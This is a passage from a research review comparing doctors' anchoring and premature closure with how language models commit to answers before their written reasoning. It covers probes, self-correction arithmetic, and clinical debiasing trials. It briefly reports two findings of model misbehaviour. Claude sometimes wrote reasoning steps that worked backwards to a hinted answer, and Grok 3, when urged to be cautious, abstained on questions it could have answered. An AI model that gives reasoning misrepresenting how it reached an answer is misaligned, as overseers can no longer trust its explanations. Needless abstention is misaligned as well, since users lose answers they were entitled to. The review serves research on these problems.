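# Detecting premature commitment in a model's computation, and whether interrupting it helps

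## Anchoring in diagnosis and early commitment in a language model

Premature commitment means settling on a judgement before gathering or using evidence that would have changed it. Doctors have long studied the problem in their own work, because settling on a diagnosis too early can leave a dangerous illness untreated. They have also tried many kinds of debiasing, which is any instruction, training, checklist or procedure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgement. Something similar happens in language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An answer can become fixed in the model's internal computation before the model has written the reasoning that should lead to it.

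*Pulmonary Embolism in a Patient With Undifferentiated Dyspnoea* (Chor, 2025) describes a 76-year-old man with known heart disease who had been short of breath for three days. His legs were swollen, his lungs crackled at the bases, and an X-ray showed an enlarged heart. He was also taking warfarin, a blood thinner that should make clots less likely. The provisional diagnosis was decompensated heart failure, a sudden worsening in which the heart can no longer cope with its load. Then his D-dimer, a blood marker that rises when the body is breaking down a clot, came back at 35,317 against an upper limit of 500. A CT scan found clots in both lungs (pulmonary embolism). Doctors gave him clot-dissolving drugs, and he went home after five days.

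The first diagnosis was reasonable, and the doctors gave it up when the blood test came back. With small changes, the case would illustrate one of three errors. If the doctors had seen the D-dimer result but put it down to infection because they already believed he had heart failure, the error would have been anchoring, which means giving an early piece of information so much weight that later evidence moves the judgement too little. If nobody had ordered the test, the error would have been premature closure, which means accepting a conclusion before enough evidence has come in or anyone has checked it. According to Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, premature closure is particularly common when a patient seems to be having a flare-up of a known disorder, as this man did.

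Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that favours a hypothesis already in mind, and to interpret evidence as favouring it. A doctor with this bias might have ordered only a natriuretic peptide test, the usual blood test for worsening heart failure, and taken a high result as proof. The man's result was high, at 5,242 against a limit of 400. But a large embolism can also cause acute heart failure, so the result was consistent with both diagnoses.

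Medical writers use these terms in overlapping ways. The US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet defines anchoring as a failure to reconsider a provisional diagnosis in the face of conflicting information, while Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, treat anchoring to first impressions as one way premature closure comes about. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that anchoring and confirmation bias need different remedies. On their account, anchoring affects how a doctor first weighs information, so a pause or a second reference point may be enough to counter it, whereas confirmation bias affects the search that follows and requires deliberately looking for contrary evidence. They add that when a doctor keeps a diagnosis despite contrary evidence,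 a researcher can't tell which bias was responsible without also knowing what the doctor suspected at the start. The same problem arises for anyone who sees only a language model's final answer.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. At each position in the text the model keeps a running state *h*, and each layer ℓ adds two contributions to it:

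*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

In each layer, the attention part brings information to each position from earlier ones, and the feed-forward part transforms what that position already holds. The resulting numbers at each layer and token are the model's activations, or hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then samples the next token from these probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

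Many models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text before the final answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the reasoning can carry intermediate results forward and change the answer, though it is not guaranteed to do so. The activations already reflect the whole question by the end of the prompt. If they favour one answer strongly enough, the model can write hundreds of tokens of reasoning without that preference changing.

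Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku showing that activations can represent content that is not yet in the text. When researchers asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, a representation of Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". In a rhyming couplet, the word "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that would end in it, and when the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit". Given a hint about the answer to a hard mathematical problem, the model sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer. The prompts were short, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

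A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A forced answer is the one a model gives when researchers cut off its reasoning at a chosen point and make it reply at once. Early exit means stopping the reasoning once the answer appears settled, usually to save computation. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs to change what it does.

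Commitment, in this literature, is the point after which a model's answer no longer changes if the model simply continues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give it an exact form for yes-or-no questions. At every token they compute

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

from the model's own probabilities for the two answers. The answer's onset is the first token at which a reader of the text could tell what the answer is. The commitment time is the first earlier token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%, and after which the preference never flips before onset. The distance between the two is the lead. On small arithmetic questions put to the model Qwen3-4B, the average lead was 17 to 31 tokens, depending on the type of question.

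### Early, settled, wrong and premature

An answer that shows up early may still change, and even if the model has already committed to it, the answer may be correct.

An answer that a model can give near the start may still change. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models could often answer arithmetic problems correctly straight from the prompt. When forced to answer partway through their reasoning, they were right less often, and they committed stably to an answer only near the end.

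A model can commit to an answer with much of its reasoning still to come. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science questions. Typically, a single sentence took the model from no clear preference to its final answer, on average nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. The timing depended heavily on the model. A Gemma model often settled after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Stopping at that point cut up to 55% of the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. The researchers excluded every problem that a model could solve without reasoning, so the reduction does not come from trivial questions.

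The measurement tracks which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. In one of Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tasks, which was to compare two sums, the model was right only 84% of the time, but its last preference before onset always matched the answer it gave. Eight of the wrong runs had settled on their wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before it appeared.

Prematurity is the hardest of the four properties to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Commitment is premature when it comes before the model has gathered or used evidence that would have changed its answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives a simple example of evidence left unused. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Qwen3-8B recommended walking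 in 194 of 210 runs, and letting it reason at length barely helped. In one run, the model briefly raised the deciding fact in its reasoning ("if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe...") but didn't pursue it.

Jo also tried to predict the model's answer from its activations just before it stated the answer. In five of the six runs examined that ended with "drive", the prediction was still "walk". Six runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model leaned toward the wrong answer early without settling on it, and that later reasoning overturned it.

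A model can also fail to gather evidence, much like the doctor who never orders the D-dimer. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models difficult blood-cancer cases in which the model had to request each finding. In the last of three rounds, the models obtained only about a quarter of the available information, and several asked for one or two items before committing to a diagnosis.

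The case of the breathless patient shows how these properties differ. His first diagnosis was early and wrong, but it was not settled, because the blood test overturned it. If nobody had ordered the test, the diagnosis would also have been settled and premature. If he had had a clot that every available test missed, the diagnosis would have been wrong but not premature, and further thought would not have corrected it. The same is true of a model's wrong answer when the model lacks a necessary fact.

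*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined records of heart-failure patients who came to emergency departments with breathlessness, and found that 1.1% had a diagnosed embolism within 30 days. A doctor who ruled out an embolism on arrival would have been right about 99 times in 100, and quickly. *Judgement and Decision Making in Clinical and Return-to-Sports Decision Making* says more generally that interpreting a case around the first impression can be an effective strategy in a busy clinic and is likely to be accurate. Interrupting early answers will therefore interrupt many correct ones.

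### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

The cost of those interruptions can be worked out exactly. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong before an intervention. Suppose the intervention turns a fraction *f* of the wrong answers right (repaired answers) and a fraction *h* of the right answers wrong (spoiled answers). Then

change in accuracy = *e*·*f* − (1 − *e*)·*h*

If 1,000 answers have *e* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.30, 100 are wrong and the intervention repairs 30 of them. Spoiling 30 of the 900 right answers would cancel that gain, so the limit on *h* is 30/900, or about 3.3%. With *e* = 0.50, the same repair rate fixes 150 of 500 wrong answers, and the intervention can spoil up to 30% of the right ones before it does net harm.

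Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same identity and stresses that it is true by arithmetic for any set of answers scored before and after an intervention. It implies that an intervention raises accuracy only if *f* exceeds *h* multiplied by (1 − *e*)/*e*. The multiplier (1 − *e*)/*e* is 3 when a model starts at 75% accuracy and 19 when it starts at 95%. At 95%, an intervention that makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong answer.

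Real counts are consistent with this. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 models to reconsider their answers without new information. The table shows four results, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The limits on *h* follow from Zhang's counts.

| Model and task | Wrong at first (*e*) | Repaired | Spoiled | *f* | *h* | Limit on *h* | Change in accuracy (points) |
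|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 10.7% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 4.2% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 14.2% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 20.5% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | 12.4% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | none | +25.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because it started with only 230 right answers and corrected 381 wrong ones. Its starting accuracy of 17% is far below what this model usually scores on GSM8K, so part of the gain may reflect an unusually weak first pass.

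The formula needs the same questions scored before and after the intervention, since overall accuracy does not reveal *f* and *h*. Reitich illustrates this with a published test in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200 after reviewing its own work. GPT-4 could have spoiled as few as 8 right answers and repaired none, or spoiled as many as 17 and repaired 9. Even for the same model, *f* and *h* vary with the intervention and the set of questions. They also change with gating, which means applying the intervention only to the cases that a detector flags.

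### Where errors can move

An intervention may remove the errors it targets without reducing the total number of errors, because it can introduce errors in other cases or of another kind. It may also replace errors with higher costs and delays.

The term (1 − *e*)·*h* measures the movement of errors to other cases. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, self-correction by five models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as the formula would suggest, since models start with more right answers on easy questions and so can spoil more. In about 70% of the spoiled answers, the model had identified a mistake that did not exist.

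An intervention can replace one kind of error with another, which is easier to miss. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and told five models that they could abstain. The models still picked an option about 70% of the time. A prompt urging caution cut this to about 48%, and in Grok 3 from 75% to 29% on one of the two question sets. But Grok 3 also became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option, so part of its improvement was needless abstention. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, so this trade-off is not inevitable.

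The corresponding error in the clinic is ordering a needless test. Chor gives the D-dimer a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 8.8%, so it catches every clot but clears fewer than one in ten patients without one. If 1,000 breathless heart-failure patients took the test and 11 had a clot, it would send all 11 for a scan, along with about 900 others. The specificity comes from hospital patients with COVID-19 and is probably too low for an ordinary emergency department, but even a much better test would produce many more false alarms than clots when so few patients have one.

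Cost and delay do not appear in an accuracy figure at all. A second pass takes time and computation even when it changes nothing, and a model made to continue past the point of commitment gives up the savings that Scalena and colleagues measured. Zhang proposes putting prices on these things. If a spoiled answer counts λ times as much as a repaired one, and the extra computation *r* costs η per unit, the value of revising every answer becomes

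*e*·*f* − λ·(1 − *e*)·*h* − η·*r*

With λ = 2, the 3.3% limit in the first example drops to about 1.7%, before accounting for computation. In the experiments, Zhang set λ to 1 and η to 0, which treats a spoiled answer as no worse than a missed repair and ignores the computation used by the second pass.

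## When doctors fix on a diagnosis: hospital records, case reviews and vignettes

In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a triage nurse types a short reason for each visit before a doctor sees the patient. For someone with heart failure who arrives out of breath, the nurse might write "shortness of breath" or "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure to the symptom. Ly and colleagues used this difference to test whether an early mention of heart failure makes doctors less likely to look for pulmonary embolism.

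Their sample was 108,019 visits to 104 VA facilities between 2011 and 2018 by patients who were short of breath and already had a heart-failure diagnosis. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits, or about 4,400. The researchers left out patients who had filled a prescription for a blood thinner in the previous 30 days, so they would not have included the man on warfarin in the opening case. The results in the table are adjusted for differences between the patients. The BNP test is the natriuretic peptide test for heart failure.

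| Outcome | Note named heart failure | Note did not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a test for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Minutes from arrival to that test | 90.4 | 74.9 | +15.5 (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Had a BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosis during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
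| Embolism diagnosis within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

When the note named heart failure, doctors tested for embolism about a third less often, and those who did test took about 15 minutes longer. They ordered more tests for heart failure and diagnosed fewer embolisms during the visit. Yet within 30 days, the rate of diagnosed embolism was nearly the same whether or not the note had named heart failure. This suggests that patients whose notes named heart failure had just as many clots, but doctors found them later.

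### How close the records come to an experiment

In a natural experiment, some circumstance outside the researchers' control sorts similar cases into groups almost as randomly as a true experiment would. The triage note comes close to this in two respects. The nurse writes it before the doctor's assessment, so the doctor's own suspicions can't have shaped it. Ly and colleagues also compared each doctor's labelled visits with that doctor's unlabelled ones, so the result can't be due to labelled patients going to doctors who order fewer tests in general.

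But what nurses write depends on the patient. Patients with the label had, on average, lived with heart failure for longer and spent more time in and out of hospital with it during the past year. Fewer of them had cancer, an earlier clot or a fast heart rate, all of which make an embolism more likely. A doctor who tested them less may have been responding to the patient rather than the note. The researchers adjusted for these factors, and they got similar though less precise results when they matched labelled visits with similar unlabelled ones. But the records lacked other relevant facts, such as whether the patient was coughing up blood, or whether the nurse knew the patient often came in with heart failure. Patients who told the nurse that their heart failure was back may also have told the doctor, who may have anchored on that.

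The 30-day rates are the best evidence against these doubts. If patients with the label had been at lower risk, fewer of them should have turned out to have an embolism. The confidence interval allows for a rate 0.23 percentage points lower, a drop of about a fifth, but testing dropped by a third. The argument assumes that an embolism diagnosed within 30 days was already present at the visit, but some patients may have developed one afterwards. The count also misses undiagnosed embolisms.

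The estimate for diagnoses during the visit is fragile, because doctors diagnosed an embolism in only about two patients with the label (0.05% of labelled visits, before adjustment). The estimate for testing is much firmer, because doctors tested about 360 patients with the label, compared with about 590 if they had tested them at the same rate as the other patients.

Even without the label, emergency doctors diagnosed only about a fifth of the embolisms found within 30 days. Ly and colleagues say that anchoring probably contributed little to the delays compared with other causes. They don't know whether the delays harmed anyone. Their patients were unusual, with an average age of 72 and only 2.5% women.

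### What reviewers find in failed diagnoses

Hospital records show what doctors ordered but not what they were thinking. Croskerry and Campbell (2021), in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, tried to reconstruct the thinking in 30 cases from two emergency departments that had all ended in a significant diagnostic failure. In a "cognitive autopsy", the doctor goes over the case in detail with a reviewer, who also collects the views of other staff and asks about conditions in the department at the time. The reviewer then lists the biases that seem to have affected the diagnosis, in the order they appeared.

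The reviewers identified 25 different biases on 168 occasions, or five to six per case. Anchoring was the most common, in 16 of the 30 cases, and also came earliest, at an average position of 1.69. Other early biases were framing (1.87), where the way someone presents the problem influences the judgement, and triage cueing (2.25), where an impression formed at triage influences what follows. Premature closure and confirmation bias came later, at average positions of 3.89 and 5.10. Each appeared in 10 cases, and the same case could count towards both.

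This order suggests a chain in which an early cue sets the direction, the doctor settles on a diagnosis, and the doctor then interprets later findings to fit it. The VA results would fit the beginning of that chain. But the positions only rank the biases within a case and don't show how much time passed between them. They also partly follow from the definitions. For example, anchoring concerns early information, so a reviewer could hardly place it last.

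A more serious problem is that the reviewers knew every diagnosis had been wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much such knowledge matters. They gave 37 doctors eight case histories and asked them to pick out the biases from a list. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The doctors reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. This is hindsight bias, in which knowing an outcome changes how people judge the decisions that led to it.

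The doctors also failed to agree on which biases were present. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.000 to 0.044 for the individual biases. Inexperience can't easily explain this, because Zwaan and colleagues recruited members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who have a professional interest in such errors. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, which would have made agreement harder.

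Hindsight may have inflated the total number of biases in the cognitive autopsy, and poor agreement between reviewers means that a different reviewer might have found anchoring in many more or many fewer than 16 cases. Overlapping definitions make agreement harder. Awanzo and Thompson describe a registry study of patients who had to move to intensive care soon after admission, and they name anchoring as the most prominent bias in one passage and premature closure in another.

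Croskerry and Campbell call all their labels "probable" and distinguish hindsight, which is ordinary learning from experience, from hindsight bias, which distorts the past. They also argue that written cases leave out the fatigue, interruptions and uncertainty of a real department. Their interviews gave them evidence that Zwaan's participants lacked, but the doctors they interviewed also knew the outcome, which could have distorted their memory of their own reasoning. The method would be stronger if reviewers didn't know the outcome and if it included correctly diagnosed cases from the same departments. Without such cases, nobody can tell whether anchoring is more common in failures than in successes.

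### Bias or lack of knowledge?

Croskerry and Campbell found definite gaps in knowledge in only five of the 30 cases. In one, a trainee didn't know that a normal chest X-ray can't rule out a pulmonary embolism. They conclude that doctors fail far more often from faulty thinking than from lack of knowledge.

Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, argue nearly the opposite. In their view, fast and slow thinking both depend on knowledge, especially knowledge gained from seeing many patients, and errors arise mainly when doctors have too little of it. They point to an experiment in which doctors saw heart tracings and chest X-rays for between 175 milliseconds and one second and judged whether they were normal. The doctors were right about 70–83% of the time, and a longer look helped only slightly. In a second experiment,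 increasing the viewing time from 5 to 20 seconds hardly changed overall accuracy, because doctors caught more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms.

Part of this dispute comes from how each side classifies the same event. Suppose a doctor could recite the features of an embolism but didn't think of it when a breathless patient arrived. Croskerry and Campbell would call this a bias, since the doctor had the knowledge and failed to apply it. Pelaccia and colleagues would say the doctor lacked the kind of experience that brings the diagnosis to mind. A review of the case can't easily settle which description is better. But the two sides make different predictions about whether teaching doctors to recognise biases will reduce errors, and trials could test those.

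### How soon doctors form hypotheses

In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University began observing students and experienced clinicians as they examined people trained to act as patients. The clinicians either thought aloud or watched a recording afterwards and explained their thinking. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that clinicians at every level formed several hypotheses within a few minutes, then looked for information to rule them in or out. Experts formed better hypotheses than novices, but not more of them, and no faster. The accuracy of these early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion.

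Other studies of the period also found that a good first idea matters. Among their measures of students' reasoning, Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) found that only the content of the students' hypotheses was related to both level of education and performance. *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* (1982) covers 62 encounters between 37 family doctors or internists and simulated patients. Both the accuracy and the promptness of the doctors' hypotheses contributed to accurate diagnosis. This doesn't contradict Norman, who compares experts with novices, because all 37 of these doctors were already in practice.

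Doctors often need very little information to think of the right diagnosis. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) describes 119 primary-care encounters. The patient's main complaint alone led doctors to a correct hypothesis in 78% of cases, and the patient's history did so in another 16%. Physical examination and quick laboratory tests rarely produced the correct hypothesis, but they did more to eliminate the alternatives.

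However, doctors may think of a diagnosis early without committing to it. In *How and when do expert emergency physicians generate and evaluate diagnostic hypotheses?* (2014), researchers filmed emergencies from the doctor's point of view, then interviewed the doctors as they watched the recordings. The doctors had formed an average of five hypotheses, most of them before meeting the patient or within the first five minutes. They ranked these hypotheses early but did not completely confirm or reject any until test results came back. The experts were recalling their own reasoning, so they may have remembered it as more open than it was.

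Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, note that in many complex cases a doctor's initial hypotheses don't include the correct diagnosis. The doctor then has to rethink the problem as findings come in, and an early psychological commitment to one hypothesis makes this harder. Elstein and Schwarz also caution that researchers have studied doctors' mistakes much more than their successes, that nobody had established how common these errors are, and that expert reasoning is probably right in most cases.

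Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues, in *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, measured what happens when doctors don't think of a serious possibility at the start. Ninety British family doctors held simulated online consultations with patients whose symptoms could be caused by cancer but also had a more ordinary explanation. One patient, for example, had a persistent cough and an existing lung disease. Each doctor thought aloud in two of the three cancer cases, and the researchers noted whether the doctor mentioned cancer after reading a short introduction and before asking for more information.

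Doctors included cancer in their diagnosis in 67 of 108 consultations (62%) when they had mentioned it at the start, compared with 26 of 104 (25%) when they hadn't. They were also more likely to refer the patient appropriately if they had thought of cancer early. Doctors who thought of it early asked more questions about it, which statistically accounted for 29% of the link between first impression and diagnosis. Those questions were a sensible way to check for cancer, and doctors who hadn't thought of it had less reason to ask them.

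These figures leave out 85 occasions when doctors said too little to show what they suspected. If all of them count as not mentioning cancer, the odds of a later cancer diagnosis are still 2.4 times higher after an early mention, down from 4.9 times in the main analysis. But the researchers didn't control which doctors thought of cancer early. Those doctors may have known more about cancer or been more cautious in general, and either could have led to more diagnoses even if the first impression had no effect.

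The same patients came back some weeks later unless the doctor had already referred them. Their main symptom had not improved, they had new ones, and some test results could be abnormal. Doctors included cancer in their diagnosis in 53% of these second consultations, compared with 49% of the first, which is not a significant difference. But the proportion of appropriate referrals rose from 33% to 57%, which means that many doctors responded to the new evidence by sending the patient to a specialist, even if they didn't write down cancer as a possibility. The doctors who saw a patient twice were also probably less inclined to suspect cancer to begin with, since they hadn't made a referral the first time.

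### Experiments that plant an anchor

To show that an early cue changes judgement, researchers need to decide who receives it, which is easy with a vignette, or short written case. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) sent family doctors in Iowa a case of a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and a mild fever. They first asked some doctors whether her chance of having a pulmonary embolism was more or less than 1%, and asked others whether it was more or less than 90%. Then they asked all the doctors for their own estimates. Of the 461 doctors they approached, 191 replied.

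Neither number contained any information about the patient, but doctors who had seen 1% gave an average estimate of 23%, and those who had seen 90% gave an average of 53%. Some doctors had learned that a patient group would review their answers and that they would have to justify them in writing, but this made no difference to the anchoring.

The two groups of doctors, however, made almost the same choices about what to do next. This is surprising, because doctors who gave higher estimates tended to choose more aggressive treatment. Brewer and colleagues found the same pattern in people with HIV who judged the risk of infection after a condom broke. They favour the explanation that the anchor affects choice in two opposite ways. It pulls the estimate towards itself, but it also changes how large a given estimate feels, so that 50% seems low just after thinking about 90%. They accept that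 a simpler explanation is possible, in which irrelevant numbers affect only the estimate.

The experiment also measured the doctors' choices coarsely, with only three levels (wait, test, or treat or admit to hospital). Nearly two-thirds chose to test, and a moderate effect of the anchor could have left most of them at that level. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat a change in a stated probability as a change in care.

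More training does not seem to protect doctors from anchoring. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 124 people ranging from medical students to practising physicians. Each scenario included someone else's earlier assessment as an anchor, and the participants' answers moved towards it. The effect did not vary significantly with their level of training or with whether they said they preferred to think rationally or intuitively. They relied more on the anchor when it came from someone with more expertise. Liaw and colleagues point out that this is reasonable, since experts usually know more, but that it also makes an expert's mistake more influential.

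That result could reflect either a bias or a sensible use of evidence. Brewer's doctors had no reason to use the number 90%, so any movement towards it was an error, but an expert's assessment is evidence and deserves some weight. To call the result anchoring, meaning that the assessment got too much weight, a researcher would need to know how much it deserved. The same question arises with the VA triage notes, where doctors may reasonably have taken "CHF" to mean that heart failure was the more likely cause.

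Martínez and Martínez add that a cue naming a disease gives the doctor a hypothesis to test as well as a starting point. They discuss an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues in which a patient's suggestion of a serious diagnosis influenced doctors' diagnoses. Before the patient spoke, nobody had asked the doctors what they suspected, so the result could reflect anchoring, confirmation bias or both.

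Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment to separate anchoring from confirmation bias by varying the type of cue and its timing independently. The cue would either name a disease or be neutral, such as telling doctors that this is their 47th patient of the day. Doctors would write down their hypotheses either before or after receiving it. Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording which tests doctors order. They would take it as evidence of confirmation bias, and not just anchoring, if doctors mostly chose tests that could support the suggested diagnosis and neglected those that could reveal an alternative. By that standard, the VA results look at least partly like confirmation bias, since doctors ordered more BNP tests and fewer tests for embolism when the note mentioned heart failure.

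Elstein and Schwarz describe research in which later information in a case received more weight than earlier information. They also note that a person who adjusts too little from a starting estimate will need more evidence than necessary to become confident. Anchoring can therefore lead to too many tests as well as too few, depending on where the doctor starts.

### Where the evidence for anchoring is strongest

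Anchoring is best documented in numerical estimates, where experiments can use plainly irrelevant anchors. For decisions about real patients, the best evidence comes from a narrower situation in which someone else has named a common and plausible diagnosis before the doctor arrives, the symptoms fit both that diagnosis and a more dangerous one, and the doctor can find the dangerous one only by choosing to test for it. It is much less clear whether the effect is as large when the first idea is the doctor's own, because researchers can't randomly assign a doctor's first idea.

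Each of the main designs lacks something that another one has:

| Design | Real patients | Cue assigned at random | Doctor's first suspicion recorded at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage notes in hospital records | Yes | No | No |
| Cognitive autopsy of failed cases | Yes | No | No, recalled afterwards |
| Simulated cancer consultations | No | No | Yes |
| Vignette with an irrelevant number | No | Yes | No |

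A study could combine these strengths by randomly varying the wording of real triage notes and asking doctors what they suspected before and after reading them, but it would still measure an average effect. If the label caused the whole difference in the VA study, about 200 of the 4,400 patients with the label missed a test they would otherwise have had. The records don't show which patients those were, or whether a doctor who didn't test had stopped considering embolism or had considered it and reasonably decided not to test.

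## Randomised tests of debiasing in medicine

If biased thinking causes many missed diagnoses, doctors who learn to recognise and counter their biases should miss fewer. Researchers have tested this idea and several other remedies, usually by giving doctors or medical students written cases with a known answer and comparing those who received the remedy with those who didn't. Because the findings are included in the written cases, these trials mostly measure how well participants use evidence rather than whether they would have ordered the decisive test.

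### Teaching about biases

Courses on bias explain common biases, illustrate them with cases and let doctors practise noticing them. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes a long course that made internal-medicine residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) better at recognising biases, but its evaluators didn't check whether the residents made fewer errors. The review also cites a study in which Smith and Slack ran a workshop for family-medicine residents, and trained teachers then helped them apply it to their own clinic patients. The residents became no better at recognising when they were at risk of bias.

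A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes a doctor take an extra step in a situation that often leads to error, such as looking for a second fracture after finding the first. Croskerry proposed teaching such strategies early in a doctor's training. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, based a 90-minute seminar on his approach. The seminar covered search satisficing, a form of premature closure in which a doctor finds one abnormality and stops looking for others, and availability bias, which makes a diagnosis seem more likely because it comes easily to mind.

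The seminar group had 145 senior medical students on a four-week emergency-medicine rotation. Another 46 students had the same 90 minutes for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed six test cases as part of an examination.

| Type of case | What the students did | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct diagnoses | Searched for a second | 52% | 48% |
| Only one correct diagnosis | Named a second anyway | 64% | 77% |
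| Uncommon diagnosis correct | Found it | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups pursued a second diagnosis at least as often when there was none as when there was one, so a stronger habit of searching could have added errors as well as removed them.

Sherbino and colleagues assigned students by rotation rather than randomising them individually. The first eight rotations had the seminar and the next three served as controls, until a curriculum change ended recruitment early. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 20 percentage points, and students may have forgotten a single seminar by the time they were tested. But a smaller pilot by the same team had found no effect even when students took the test immediately afterwards.

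Hartigan and colleagues also describe a successful randomised trial in which Jenkins taught mental-health professionals about reasoning errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, and how to counter them. The trained group made fewer errors in written cases designed to provoke them. Concentrating on one disorder may have helped, because the professionals knew where errors were likely. The cases were also built around the errors taught in the course, which would have favoured the trained group.

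In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker* (2025), students examined diagnostic failures, including the reasoning errors and wider system failures behind them. The paper reports that students' diagnostic reasoning improved, but this does not show that they make fewer errors with patients.

### Checklists and slowing down

A checklist can present the lesson during diagnosis, so the doctor doesn't have to remember it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes two types. A content-specific checklist lists things to examine, such as the heart rate on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A process-focused checklist prompts more deliberate thinking, with questions such as "what else can it be?"

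*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a process-focused checklist called SLOW. Its letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, look for what may be lacking, consider the opposite (the prompt aimed at anchoring) and think of the worst case. Doctors and medical students worked through ten online cases, each designed to trigger a bias, and a random half of the participants had to complete the checklist after every case.

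The checklist group averaged 2.8 correct answers out of ten, compared with 3.1 in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer correct answers to 0.45 more. O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for an improvement of ten percentage points, or one more correct answer, so the result counts against a benefit of that size even though the trial was much smaller than planned. But only 76 of the 300 people who started gave usable answers, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

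The checklist also did not significantly slow people down. Those who used it took 1,472 seconds on average and the others took 1,359. Some may have clicked through the prompts without thinking. In separate interviews, doctors thought aloud as they worked, and some who used the checklist went back and reconsidered. Their plans for the patient were often safer, even when the diagnosis was no more accurate. O'Sullivan and Schofield warn, however, that their own hopes for the tool might have influenced how they interpreted the interviews.

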